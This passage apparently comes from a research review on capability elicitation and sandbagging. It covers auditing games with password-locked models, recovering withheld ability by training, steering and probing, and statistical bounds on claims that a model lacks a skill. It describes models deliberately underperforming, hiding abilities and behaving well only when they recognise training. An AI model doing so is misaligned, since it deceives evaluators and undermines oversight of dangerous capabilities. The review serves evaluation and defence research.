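The team's expectations made this worse. Yew was a copy of the reference model with extra layers that changed only its apparent size, but the team expected a larger model to do better and became suspicious when it didn't. An AI tool for analysing transcripts also misjudged Baobab, a benign model. It reported strong evidence of sandbagging, partly because Baobab wrote impossible sums such as "33.9 - 105.7 = 33.9" and partly because its accuracy was suspiciously close to 50%.

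Scores could also rise by chance. The team had to judge 21 model-test pairs, so running sixteen prompts on each would give 336 comparisons. If 5% of these showed a striking rise by chance, the team would see about 17 such rises even if no model was withholding ability. Repeating the runs would reduce this problem, but the team found it hard to repeat them often enough.

Prompting did lead the team to correctly flag one model, Oak, whose score on the hacking challenges rose by 8 points, or about six of the 78 challenges. But the team never found a principled way to tell a rise like this from the rises in benign models. Probes, which read a model's internal activity, correctly pointed to Cedar, but the team didn't trust them enough to change its verdict.

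### What one demonstration restored

Once the blue team had training access, it chose one successful solution for each test, written by a stronger model. It trained the suspected model on that solution many times and kept the version whose score had risen most. Cedar's scores rose above the level the password unlocked, and generally rose most on the tests where it had been withholding most. The team ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking challenges. When the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by 35 points.

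One demonstration was enough because Cedar already had the skill, as Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models did. The demonstration only had to make Cedar's good way of answering more likely than its poor one.

The demonstration may have to come from the test in question. Cedar generally improved on other tests too, but demonstrations from other tests barely changed Oak's hacking score. Training the models not to refuse harmful requests also did not restore performance. A tester who trains a model only on convenient tasks could therefore miss an ability that the model withholds on one kind of task.

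Benign models also improved after one demonstration. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the reference model gained 10 on some of the reasoning tasks. A benign model can score below its best at first, perhaps because it answers too hastily or in the wrong format, and a good example can correct that. The reference model gained the same 10 points on reasoning when the example was about programming. A programming example is unlikely to teach common-sense reasoning, so the ability was probably already latent in the model, even though nobody had trained the model to withhold it.

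In tic-tac-toe, the opponent always responds in the same way, so a model can win by repeating the moves in the demonstration. Most models' scores rose to nearly 100%, which shows very little about how well they play.

The password raised Oak's hacking score by only 13 points, so about 22 of the 35 points gained from training did not come from ability the password unlocked. The demonstration may have taught Oak something or corrected an ordinary weakness in how it answered, and keeping the best version may have raised the score somewhat by luck. A tester without the password would have overestimated how much ability Oak was hiding.

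According to the researchers' later analysis, the blue team would probably have caught Oak and cleared Yew if it had had more time. Baobab's gain on the science questions would still have looked suspicious.

The researchers recommend that developers train models on the task under test to remove any sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it. This training can bring out both withheld ability and ability that the first prompt failed to elicit, so it suits a tester who only needs to know what a model can do. But a tester deciding whether to trust the model needs to tell the two kinds apart. The evidence for the recommendation is also narrow, because both models that withheld ability came from the same Llama model and all the tests had clear right answers.

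### How much a large rise proves

Suppose that one model in ten withholds ability. After training on one demonstration, 95% of withholding models show a large rise in score, and so do 30% of ordinary ones. These invented rates give the following results for 1,000 models:

| Result after training | Withholding models | Ordinary models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large rise | 95 | 270 | 365 |
| No large rise | 5 | 630 | 635 |
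| All models | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

P(withholding | large rise) = 95 / 365 ≈ 26%

The test flags 95% of withholding models and 30% of ordinary ones, so a large rise is about 3.2 times as likely from a withholding model. But ordinary models outnumber withholding ones 9 to 1, so almost three-quarters of the models the test flags are ordinary.

The test is much better at ruling out withholding. A model that shows no large rise has less than a 1% chance of withholding ability (5 / 635). But this assumes that training brings out nearly all withheld abilities, and the evidence for that comes from password-locked models, which may be unusually easy to unlock. If training worked on only half of the withholding models, a model that showed no large rise would still have a 7% chance of withholding (50 / 680), not much below the original 10%.

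The result also depends on how probable sandbagging was thought to be before the test. The same large rise would increase a probability of 1% to only 3%, but a probability of 50% to 76%. Testers have little basis for choosing a starting probability, because measuring how often real models sandbag would require a reliable way to detect sandbagging.

A large rise can increase the probability that a model is withholding ability from 10% to 90% only if such rises occur in no more than about 1.2% of ordinary models. To be reasonably confident of a rate that low, a tester would need to see no large rises among about 250 ordinary models (by the 3/n rule for zero successes in n attempts), but the main auditing game had three benign models.

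More tests would help if their errors were independent. With the same rates, large rises on two independent tests would bring the probability of withholding to 53%, and large rises on three would bring it to 78%. But if an ordinary model improves on one test because it learned from the example how to lay out its answers, it will probably improve on the next for the same reason. The second rise then adds little evidence that the model is withholding ability.

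### Recovering ability with weak supervisors

Training a model on good demonstrations requires someone who can produce them, and there may be no one who can if the model is better at the task than the people and models that check its work. Ryd and colleagues (2026) asked whether weaker supervisors could still bring out withheld ability. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way* describes their study.

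A red team trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to underperform when its instructions told it to, and the model then gave wrong answers in up to 90% of cases. A blue team tried to restore the model's performance on olympiad mathematics, science questions and competitive programming. The blue team had two weaker models as supervisors, GPT-4o-mini and the even weaker Llama 3.1 8B, and ten example answers known to be correct.

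| Training method | Share of full performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on GPT-4o-mini's answers | 85% to 94% |
| Fine-tuning on Llama 3.1 8B's answers | 40% on mathematics |
| Fine-tuning on ten verified answers | 83% to 99% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | Little or none in nearly all runs |
| Fine-tuning on a weak supervisor's answers, then reinforcement learning | 88% to 99%, even with Llama 3.1 8B |

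Reinforcement learning on its own failed for two reasons. When a weak supervisor graded the model's answers, the model learned to write convincing wrong ones, so its rewards rose without its accuracy improving. When the blue team used the ten verified answers for grading instead, the grading was always correct, but the model gave wrong answers so consistently that it never produced a right one to learn from.

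Fine-tuning first on the supervisor's answers stopped the model from habitually giving wrong ones. It then produced some right answers during reinforcement learning, which the rewards made more common. Greenblatt and colleagues had similarly found that a few mediocre demonstrations gave their locked models a better starting point.

A supervisor model that does badly at olympiad mathematics is unlikely to have taught a stronger model to do well at it, so the stronger model probably had most of the recovered ability before the training.

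The method worked much less well when the model could tell training from deployment. With the very weak supervisor, recovery fell from 88% to 36% on mathematics and from 99% to 60% on science questions. A model that recognises training can answer correctly during it and underperform again afterwards. Developers who rely on training to remove sandbagging therefore have to make training look the same as deployment to the model, including in the format of the prompts. This becomes harder as models get better at recognising tests.

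The study used short, single-step tasks, and the sandbagging came from narrow fine-tuning, which may have made it easier to remove than a habit that a model developed by itself. Ryd and colleagues could also calculate how much of the model's ability the training had recovered because they knew its full performance. An evaluator testing an unfamiliar model would see its score rise and then level off, without knowing whether the training had recovered 40% of its ability or 99%.

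### Abilities that resist elicitation

Some hidden abilities may be impossible to elicit with any practical method. Draguns, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *AI Models Can Provably Hide Arbitrary Capabilities*, prove under cryptographic assumptions that someone can hide an ability so that it stays hard to elicit even for a tester with full access to the model's weights. Detection methods face a similar problem when opponents adapt, which *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026) examines by attacking a statistical audit over several rounds.

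If a tester doesn't trust the people who trained a model, failed elicitation can't rule out a hidden ability, however thorough the attempt. Reliable training records would help, because they could show that nobody tried to hide an ability. They would be less useful against strategic sandbagging, which a model might develop without anyone intending it.

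## What evidence from inside the model adds

Interpretability researchers study the computations inside neural networks, so they can look for the mechanism behind a model's success instead of inferring it from scores. They consider a capability latent if the mechanism existed before elicitation and was only activated by it, and created if elicitation built the mechanism.

A latent mechanism should already work as a unit, so that a small and general change is enough to start it. It isn't enough for suitable parts to exist somewhere in the network. Ramanujan and colleagues found a good image classifier among random weights, for example, but only by using labelled photographs to choose which weights to keep.

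### When a probe learns the task itself

The simplest internal evidence comes from a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. If a probe can read the right answer from the activations when the model gives a wrong one, the model seems to have had the right answer. But the probe was trained on labelled examples, so it may be computing the answer itself. The same doubt applies to a long prompt or a fine-tuning set.

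Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure the problem. They trained probes to name each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language network from 2018. For comparison, they built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept in every sentence. "Cat" might count as a verb and "ran" as an adjective. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. The gap between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

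Selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real task. The probe with 1,000 hidden units also memorises random labels almost perfectly, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is poor evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their order. A linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points less selective, perhaps because individual words are easier to identify in the first layer.

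Later papers dispute how to build the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one label in the control task, so the task tests memorization and is unlike real language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74.48% on a control task, so selectivity would rank it worst of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests ranked it best. The paper questions the assumption that activations contain nothing useful for a random task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead counts the bits needed to send the labels to someone who has the activations, much as Donoway and colleagues count the bits that Alice sends to Bob.

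Researchers still use control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, defines selectivity as Hewitt and Liang did. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will produce a correct answer when researchers copy them into a run without reasoning. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. The paper therefore trains control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

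A selective probe still shows only that the information is there. The rest of the network may never use it.

### Changing the activations and checking the output

To find out whether a model uses some part of its activations, researchers change that part and check the output. In one common method, called patching, they run the model on a normal prompt and on a scrambled one, then copy activations from the scrambled run into the normal run. The effect on the probability of the right answer measures how much those activations matter:

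Patching score = (probability after patching − original probability) / original probability

If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the score is −0.75, and the patched part probably contributes a lot.

These tests can give both false positives and false negatives. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, cite evidence that changing activations along a direction can alter the output even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. They also cite a finding that later layers can compensate when researchers disable an attention layer, so disabling a layer may have no visible effect even if the model normally uses it.

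### Comparing circuits before and after fine-tuning

Researchers can use patching to map the circuit for a task, the set of components that together carry it out, and then look for the same circuit after training. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues did this in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) with Meta's Llama-7B and three fine-tuned versions. Their prompts listed seven boxes with an object in each, then asked what one box contained. Two of the versions had been fine-tuned on arithmetic, yet they scored much higher on the box task than the original model.

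In Llama-7B, the circuit consisted of 72 attention heads, which move information between tokens. Prakash and colleagues tested the circuit alone by replacing each remaining head's output with that head's average output.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Whole model | 72-head circuit alone | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 0% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 0% |
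| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with small added weights | 82% | 73% | 1% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, changing all weights | 82% | 72% | 1% |

The heads also do the same job in all four models. They find the box's position in the list, pass it along and use it to retrieve the object. Llama-7B did better when the researchers copied parts of the circuit's activations into it from the fine-tuned models.

Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning enhances existing mechanisms, and they stress that the original circuit provides at least 88% of each fine-tuned model's performance. But most of that performance was there before fine-tuning. Arithmetic training added 16 points, and the original circuit's 72 heads alone account for only 6 or 7 of them. When the researchers mapped the arithmetic models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72. The training seems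 to have improved the old mechanism and brought in new parts. Llama-7B could already do the task two-thirds of the time before fine-tuning, so these results show how a model improves at a task, and going from complete failure to success might look different inside.

Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) had reached a similar conclusion with artificial tasks in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They report that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities and usually adds a thin "wrapper" that makes them look different. A few steps of further training on a relevant task brought the hidden capabilities back. This matches how quickly Greenblatt and colleagues unlocked their password-locked models.

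### Steering a base model towards a reasoning model

Newer work tests whether models trained to reason at length use mechanisms that their base models already had. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to rebuild the difference between the two kinds of model from simple parts:

1. They sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's solutions into 5 to 15 categories of operation. Checking a result and setting a subgoal are operations of this kind.
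2. For each category, they trained a direction that pushes the base model towards the reasoning model's next token when added to its activations.
3. They let the base model write the solution while the reasoning model ran alongside. Where the two chose different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations selected a category, and the base model received the matching direction.

They tested nine pairs of models on three sets of mathematics problems. When the reasoning model had trained only by reinforcement learning, the steered base model recovered about 76% of the gap on average. When it had learned from a teacher's solutions, the figure was 11%. Three of the pairs share the base model Qwen2.5-32B, and their scores on MATH500, the harder of the two standard tests, make the clearest comparison:

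| How the reasoning model trained | Base | Steered base | Reasoning model | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Teacher's solutions | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| Solutions, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use operations it already has, while training on a teacher's solutions adds new ones. Yue and colleagues' results support this inference, since the distilled model in their study outperformed its base model at every number of attempts.

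In Du and colleagues' smaller steering experiment, most of the gain was in formatting. Formatting is less likely to explain the gain in Venhoff and colleagues' experiment, because another language model graded the answers and agreed closely with human graders. Venhoff and colleagues also tested each part of their method on two of the pairs. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap. With randomly chosen categories it recovered 20% to 28%, and with random directions of the same size it did worse than no steering.

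Testing random directions rules out that any disturbance would help, but it can't show that the trained directions contain nothing new. The researchers fitted the trained directions to the reasoning model's tokens. For a base model with 1.5 billion parameters, 15 directions of 1,536 numbers each hold about 46 kilobytes at 16 bits per number, which is enough to store a short method.

The reasoning model also helps during the test. Venhoff and colleagues argue that steering only 5% to 12% of tokens carries too little information to produce the right answers by itself. This isn't quite right by the information criterion, because choosing among 15 categories at 50 places in a 1,000-token solution can convey nearly 200 bits, while specifying a whole number from 0 to 999 takes only 10. It is still implausible that the steering passes along the answers, because the same few directions have to serve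 every problem.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that the base models already had many of the operations. The reasoning model determined when to steer, and recovery fell sharply when the researchers steered at random positions instead. Someone with only the base model would have to find the right timing some other way. The low figure for teacher-trained models is harder to interpret, because the teacher may have taught new operations or, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge, their method of finding directions may have missed something.

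### Abilities that appear before prompts can reach them

If elicitation only activates an existing mechanism, it should fail on a version of the model from before that mechanism formed. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) could test this in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* because they followed small image generators throughout training. They trained the generators on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which were not in the training data.

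They made the request in three ways. The first was an ordinary prompt, which for these models is a set of numbers describing size and colour. The second exaggerated the colour, for example by changing its red, green and blue values from 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7. The third added or subtracted the components for particular properties inside the model.

The exaggerated prompt and the internal change both started working at about 6,000 training steps in all five runs. The ordinary prompt started working at about 8,000 steps in some runs and never worked in the others.

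The early failures make this unusually strong evidence, because a copy of the same model from slightly earlier in training is close to an ideal control. The methods that later succeeded failed on that copy, so they can't have supplied the ability to combine "small" with "blue". Two dissimilar methods began to work at the same point in training, and so did a third, in which the researchers moved the part that reads the prompt from the finished model into earlier copies. This makes it less likely that the earlier copy already had the ability and merely responded to different directions.

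Park and colleagues found a similar gap with photographs of faces. Their model's training data included no women with hats, and ordinary prompts never got the model to draw one in 2 million training steps, but an internal change did. They suggest that generative models generally acquire hidden abilities suddenly. Their evidence comes from image models and a few simple properties, so this remains a hypothesis for language models. It is consistent with Hu and Frank's finding that easier test methods reveal a language model's grasp of grammar earlier in training.

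### Internal changes to models that underperform

Two 2026 studies tried to recover withheld ability by changing a model's internal activity. Tan and colleagues used 48 test models built from Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Some were told to answer science questions wrongly, some needed a password to perform well, and some were trained with reinforcement learning to fail when told in the prompt that they were being evaluated. The rest were circuit-broken, meaning they were password-locked models trained further so that their activations moved far from their usual values whenever the password was missing.

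For each model, the researchers averaged the activations on 40 questions with the lock off and again with it on. The line between the two averages gave them a direction. On new questions, with the lock on, they moved the activations along that line to the honest average at a single layer and left everything else alone. They scored the result as a share of the lost accuracy:

Recovery = (accuracy with the edit − locked accuracy) / (honest accuracy − locked accuracy)

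The edit recovered at least 70% of the lost accuracy in 28 of the 33 models that were not circuit-broken, and the median recovery across all 33 was 96%. On a second set of questions, with the same layers and directions, 25 of the 33 met that threshold and the median was 82%. The edit failed in all 15 circuit-broken models.

The edit uses the same target value for every question, so it can't contain the answers. Some of the locked models' scores were already evidence of latent capability before the edit. One password-locked Llama model got 2% of its multiple-choice questions right, far below chance, so it must have used the right answers to avoid them. The Llama models locked by reinforcement learning all scored 26%, which doesn't provide that evidence, but the edit still recovered at least 95% of their lost accuracy.

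To explain the results, Tan and colleagues propose that early layers record that the model should underperform and a later layer uses this record to determine the answer, so an edit works only between the two. Edits at other layers mostly failed in the way this account predicts. Editing along random directions at the right layer would be a useful further control, as would applying the edit to a model that had never learned the science.

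Their second method recovered the full ability, even in circuit-broken models, by replaying the traces that the password leaves in the model's attention. They prove that this performs the same computation as putting the password in the prompt, so it adds no independent evidence that the ability was there. Traces of a wrong password in the same format worked just as well, which is a more useful finding for testers.

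*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* examined four larger models, with 20 to 70 billion parameters, whose prompts encouraged wrong answers. It measured how closely the outputs of different attention heads varied together. Under sandbagging, heads that normally vary together did so less, and this change was bigger than the one caused by rewording an honest prompt. The researchers then switched off the heads whose links to other heads had weakened most.

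On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, switching off the selected heads raised Mistral-24B's score from about 24% to 53% and Qwen3-32B's from 27% to 65%. Switching off the same number of random heads made almost no difference. Switching off the selected heads also raised scores more than switching off random heads from the same layers or random heads with equally many links. On the full test of more than 13,000 questions, Mistral's gain was smaller, at 12 to 18 points.

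Switching components off seems less likely than training a direction to add a skill. Honest accuracy also fell by no more than 1.25 points in any of the main comparisons, so the selected heads contributed little to answering.

The researchers also trained small adjustments to the selected heads on four solved examples, which brought Mistral-24B to 71%. The same training on random heads brought the model to 55%, so most of the gain from training didn't depend on finding the right heads.

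The results were weaker on four Mistral models whose underperformance came from training. Switching heads off added at most 1.4 points to what prompting had recovered. Training the heads clearly beat prompting on only one of the four, a circuit-broken model, by 39% to 28%. On one password-locked model, starting the reply with a phrase introducing the correct answer gave 57%, while training the heads gave 52%. The paper also says it doesn't establish a causal link between the weakened connections and sandbagging.

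### Whether steering reveals a skill or adds one

A steering direction is another kind of input, and an experimenter can fit it to labelled examples just as Elsayed and colleagues fitted their borders. How the experimenter obtained the direction therefore matters, because an average difference between two conditions, like the one Tan and colleagues used, contains much less information about the task than a direction trained on correct solutions.

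Random directions should be the same size as the real one and tested the same way. If the experimenter tried the real direction at 20 layers and kept the best result, they should do the same for each random direction.

Steering experiments also need a control model. Copying the steering direction from the tested model to the control is rarely enough, because two separately trained models may represent the same thing along different directions. The experimenter can instead repeat the whole procedure on the control model or, like Park and colleagues, use an earlier version of the tested model as the control.

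It also helps to test tasks that the steering should not affect. Higher scores on all of them would suggest that steering has a general benefit, such as longer or tidier answers, and lower scores would suggest damage. For a model suspected of sandbagging, researchers can run this check by asking the same questions under an honest prompt.

### What these methods cannot yet show for frontier models

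All of this work requires access to a model's activations, which outside testers of commercial models usually don't have. Developers have that access, but the experiments cover only models of at most 70 billion parameters and tasks with short, checkable answers. Prakash and colleagues needed 72 attention heads to explain how a model names one object in a box. An attack on a computer network can take thousands of tokens and many tool calls, and none of these studies traces a mechanism for a task that long.

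The researchers also had working examples to draw on. Tan and colleagues locked a model themselves, then copied its internal state from an honest run, and Venhoff and colleagues had a finished reasoning model to imitate. A tester whose model fails at every attempt has no successful run to trace or honest state to restore. Tan and colleagues list how to edit a model this way without an honest run as a question for future work.

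Failing to find an ability inside a model is weak evidence that the ability is absent. The circuit-broken models kept most of their ability, but a tester who relied on the single-layer edit would have missed it in all 15.

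## How much elicitation effort supports a claim of absence

A failed test is evidence that a model lacks a capability only if the test would probably have revealed it. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is as likely as not to have some dangerous skill, and every attempt to elicit it fails. If the same effort would reveal the skill in 90% of models that have it, the probability that this model has it falls from 50% to 9%:

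(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.09

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a skill, and the elicitation effort would reveal the skill, if present, only 10% of the time, as one plain prompt might. A score of zero then lowers the probability that the model has the skill only to 47%. The same score would lower it further if the effort were more likely to reveal the skill.

The elicitation gap is the difference between the score that testers obtained and the score someone could get from the same model with better elicitation. *Frontier Lag* uses the term and credits Apollo Research with the observation behind it, that models which fail without examples, tools or a supporting program often succeed once they have them. The definition needs a limit on resources, because with unlimited help almost any network could do almost any task:

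Elicitation gap = best score reachable with resources R − score in the test

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) sets R at roughly the effort a motivated bad actor would make, including fine-tuning, better prompts and more computation per answer. It acknowledges that this gives no clear stopping point, since testers can always find another improvement. Testers could deliberately exceed an attacker's effort, but the paper describes this as probably too conservative and leaves open how much effort is appropriate.

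Nobody can observe the best reachable score directly. Testers have to estimate the gap from what extra effort has achieved before.

### Measured gains from more effort

An early attempt to put different methods on one scale came from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed ways of improving a finished model and asked how much extra training computation would have raised its score by the same amount. If a model trained with computation C would have needed C′ to do as well without the method, then:

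Compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

For example, Toolformer is a 6.7-billion-parameter model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computation to train. The gain was therefore more than 20, and the fine-tuning took about 0.1% as much computation as the original training. Most of the methods in the review had gains above 5.

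Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's experiments and don't have high confidence in any single estimate. The measure also can't be used to distinguish latent capabilities from created ones, because it includes gains from tools such as a calculator, which does the arithmetic itself.

Recent work has focused on how many tokens a model may use before the tester stops it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular gave models unusually high token limits on private hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the higher limit cost about $10, which an attacker could easily afford.

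AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect as a time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled human) that a model completes with a given probability. At an 80% success rate on hacking tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon of the best current models from roughly 2 hours to 14. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest ones first. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a limit below 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have concluded that none of them could complete it.

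Other tasks respond much less. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised the limits on five public benchmarks for six models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They also let the models summarise their earlier work and submit new answers.

| Benchmark | Typical limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
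| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains are uncertain, since their margins of error are almost as big as the gains and the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems. The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the typical limits were already high. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on those benchmarks by about 25%. By contrast, the typical limit on HealthBench is tiny, but a budget hundreds of times larger still made almost no difference.

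Spending is also an imperfect measure of effort. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, rose with the budget. On a benchmark of defensive security work, though, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest at a lower cost than some models that did worse. A tester who reports only a large budget hasn't shown that the model could use it well.

### A protocol, step by step

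AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist that AISI researchers follow. It starts with a baseline (the score from a simple set-up) and a small pilot study. Without a baseline, a tester can't tell how much later elicitation raised the score. Researchers also decide in advance how they will analyse the results.

The checklist also tells researchers to avoid leaked data and to allow for differences between the tasks they develop on and the tasks they test on. With 150 hacking tasks, a tester might use 50 to improve the prompts and tools and leave the other 100 untouched until the end. Choosing the best of many prompts inflates the score on the first 50, but not on the other 100. The two sets must also resemble each other. If the 50 are all about websites and the 100 are about industrial equipment, a low final score may only show that the tester tuned the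 prompts and tools for the wrong kind of task.

The next step is to find out why the model fails. AISI's checklist covers detecting and fixing "egregious failures", and *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* warns that software bugs can make a task unsolvable without anyone noticing. A tester who read 40 failed runs from the development tasks might sort them like this (the numbers are invented):

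| Cause of failure | Runs | What the tester does next |
|---|---|---|
| A tool crashed or the task was broken | 6 | Repairs it and runs the task again |
| The model refused | 5 | Rewords the request or trains the model not to refuse |
| The model ran out of tokens | 9 | Raises the limit |
| The model misread the task or gave up early | 8 | Changes the instructions |
| The model understood the task and made a technical mistake | 12 | Counts it as evidence of inability |

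Only 12 of the 40 failures are good evidence that the model lacks the skill. The other 28 may disappear once the tester improves the setup.

Evaluators need to record each improvement they make to elicitation. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, asks them to write down what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. It requires the same marking criteria for every model but allows different prompts, because evaluators learn little about what a model could do from a prompt that suits it badly. AISI's researchers also report methods that didn't work.

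Then the tester has to decide when to stop. McFadyen and colleagues use a measure that could serve as a rule. They compare the score at the token limit with the score at half the limit and convert the difference into points per tenfold increase:

Growth at the limit = (score at limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

Growth counts as weak if it is below 1 point for each tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scores 20% at 25 million tokens and 22% at 50 million, its growth is 6.6 points, so the tester should raise the limit again. By this measure, all six models were still improving at the limit on TerminalBench, and so were all ten that AISI had tested on 71 hacking tasks. Even 50 million tokens per attempt was therefore too few to justify stopping.

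With 500 runs, one extra success adds 0.2 points to the score, so luck in one or two runs can decide whether growth counts as weak under the rule. A flat curve is also evidence only about the kind of effort the tester increased. McFadyen and colleagues caution that different tools, or a different way of dividing the tokens between attempts, might still produce gains. The tester should check that new prompts, tools and fine-tuning have also stopped helping. Even then, if someone trained the model to hide an ability, that ability may be impossible to elicit by any practical method.

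Finally, the tester can leave a safety margin for untried methods. Davidson and colleagues propose a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start at a lower level of capability than the one considered hazardous. If a score of 50% would be dangerous and better elicitation might add 15 points, the measures should start at 35%. They propose this because improving a finished model is cheap. They cite an estimate of $50 million for the computation used to train GPT-4, and some fine-tuning costs less than 0.01% of the original training, which would be under $5,000. Many more people could therefore improve a model after release than could train one. Past gains from larger token budgets alone range from almost nothing on HealthBench to about 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam, so they are an imprecise guide to the size of the margin.

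### What 300 failures can rule out

Suppose a tester runs one prompt 300 times on one task and the model fails every time. If its chance of success on each attempt is p, the probability of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The model's success rate with this prompt is therefore probably below about 1%. The 3/n rule gives almost the same answer because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it for more than 30 cases, to remind surgeons that a record without complications doesn't mean an operation has no risk. (A two-sided interval, which allows 2.5% at each end, gives the slightly higher bound of 1.2% for Shigemura's 300 outputs.)

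A 1% chance of success per attempt becomes a large chance over 100 attempts. To show that someone who can make 100 attempts has less than about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, the tester needs to lower the upper bound to 0.05% per attempt, which takes about 6,000 runs without a success. At $10 a run, that costs $60,000 for a single task.

Most evaluations make far fewer attempts. McFadyen and colleagues ran each task five times under each condition, and five failures are still consistent with a success rate of up to 45%. When they compared generations of models, they counted a model as able to do a task only if it succeeded in at least two independent runs, to exclude lucky successes. This standard is sensible for showing that a model can do something, but it makes it too easy to claim that a model can't. A model that succeeds on 10% of its attempts has a 92% chance of falling short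 of the standard in five runs.

Spreading the attempts over many tasks has a similar drawback. If a model fails ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, its average success rate is probably below 1%, but its rate on any one task could be as high as 26%. This matters when the capability is dangerous, because occasional success on a single task may be enough to cause harm.

None of these bounds applies to a prompt that the tester didn't use. To learn anything about other prompts, the tester has to sample them too. Suppose all the prompts come at random from the same source, such as one team of writers, and call a prompt "good" if it works at least half the time. The same 300 failures then support different conclusions:

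| How the tester divides 300 failures | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| One prompt, 300 attempts | 1% success rate with that prompt, and no limit for others |
| 50 prompts, 6 attempts each | 6% of the team's prompts are good |
| 300 prompts, 1 attempt each | 2% of the team's prompts are good |

Trying more prompts, each fewer times, gives a tighter limit on how common prompts that elicit the capability are. But the limit applies only to prompts the testing team would write. A chemist or a skilled hacker might write kinds of prompts the team never would, and the calculation doesn't cover fine-tuning.

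The bound also assumes that each attempt gave the model a fair chance to succeed. If a broken tool caused all 300 failures, they are no more evidence about the model than one failure would be.

### When effort produces false successes

More effort also gives a model more ways to pass without having the capability. In McFadyen and colleagues' experiment, a model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, and the run counted as a success if any was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, but only 9.3 when it wasn't. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most benchmarks.

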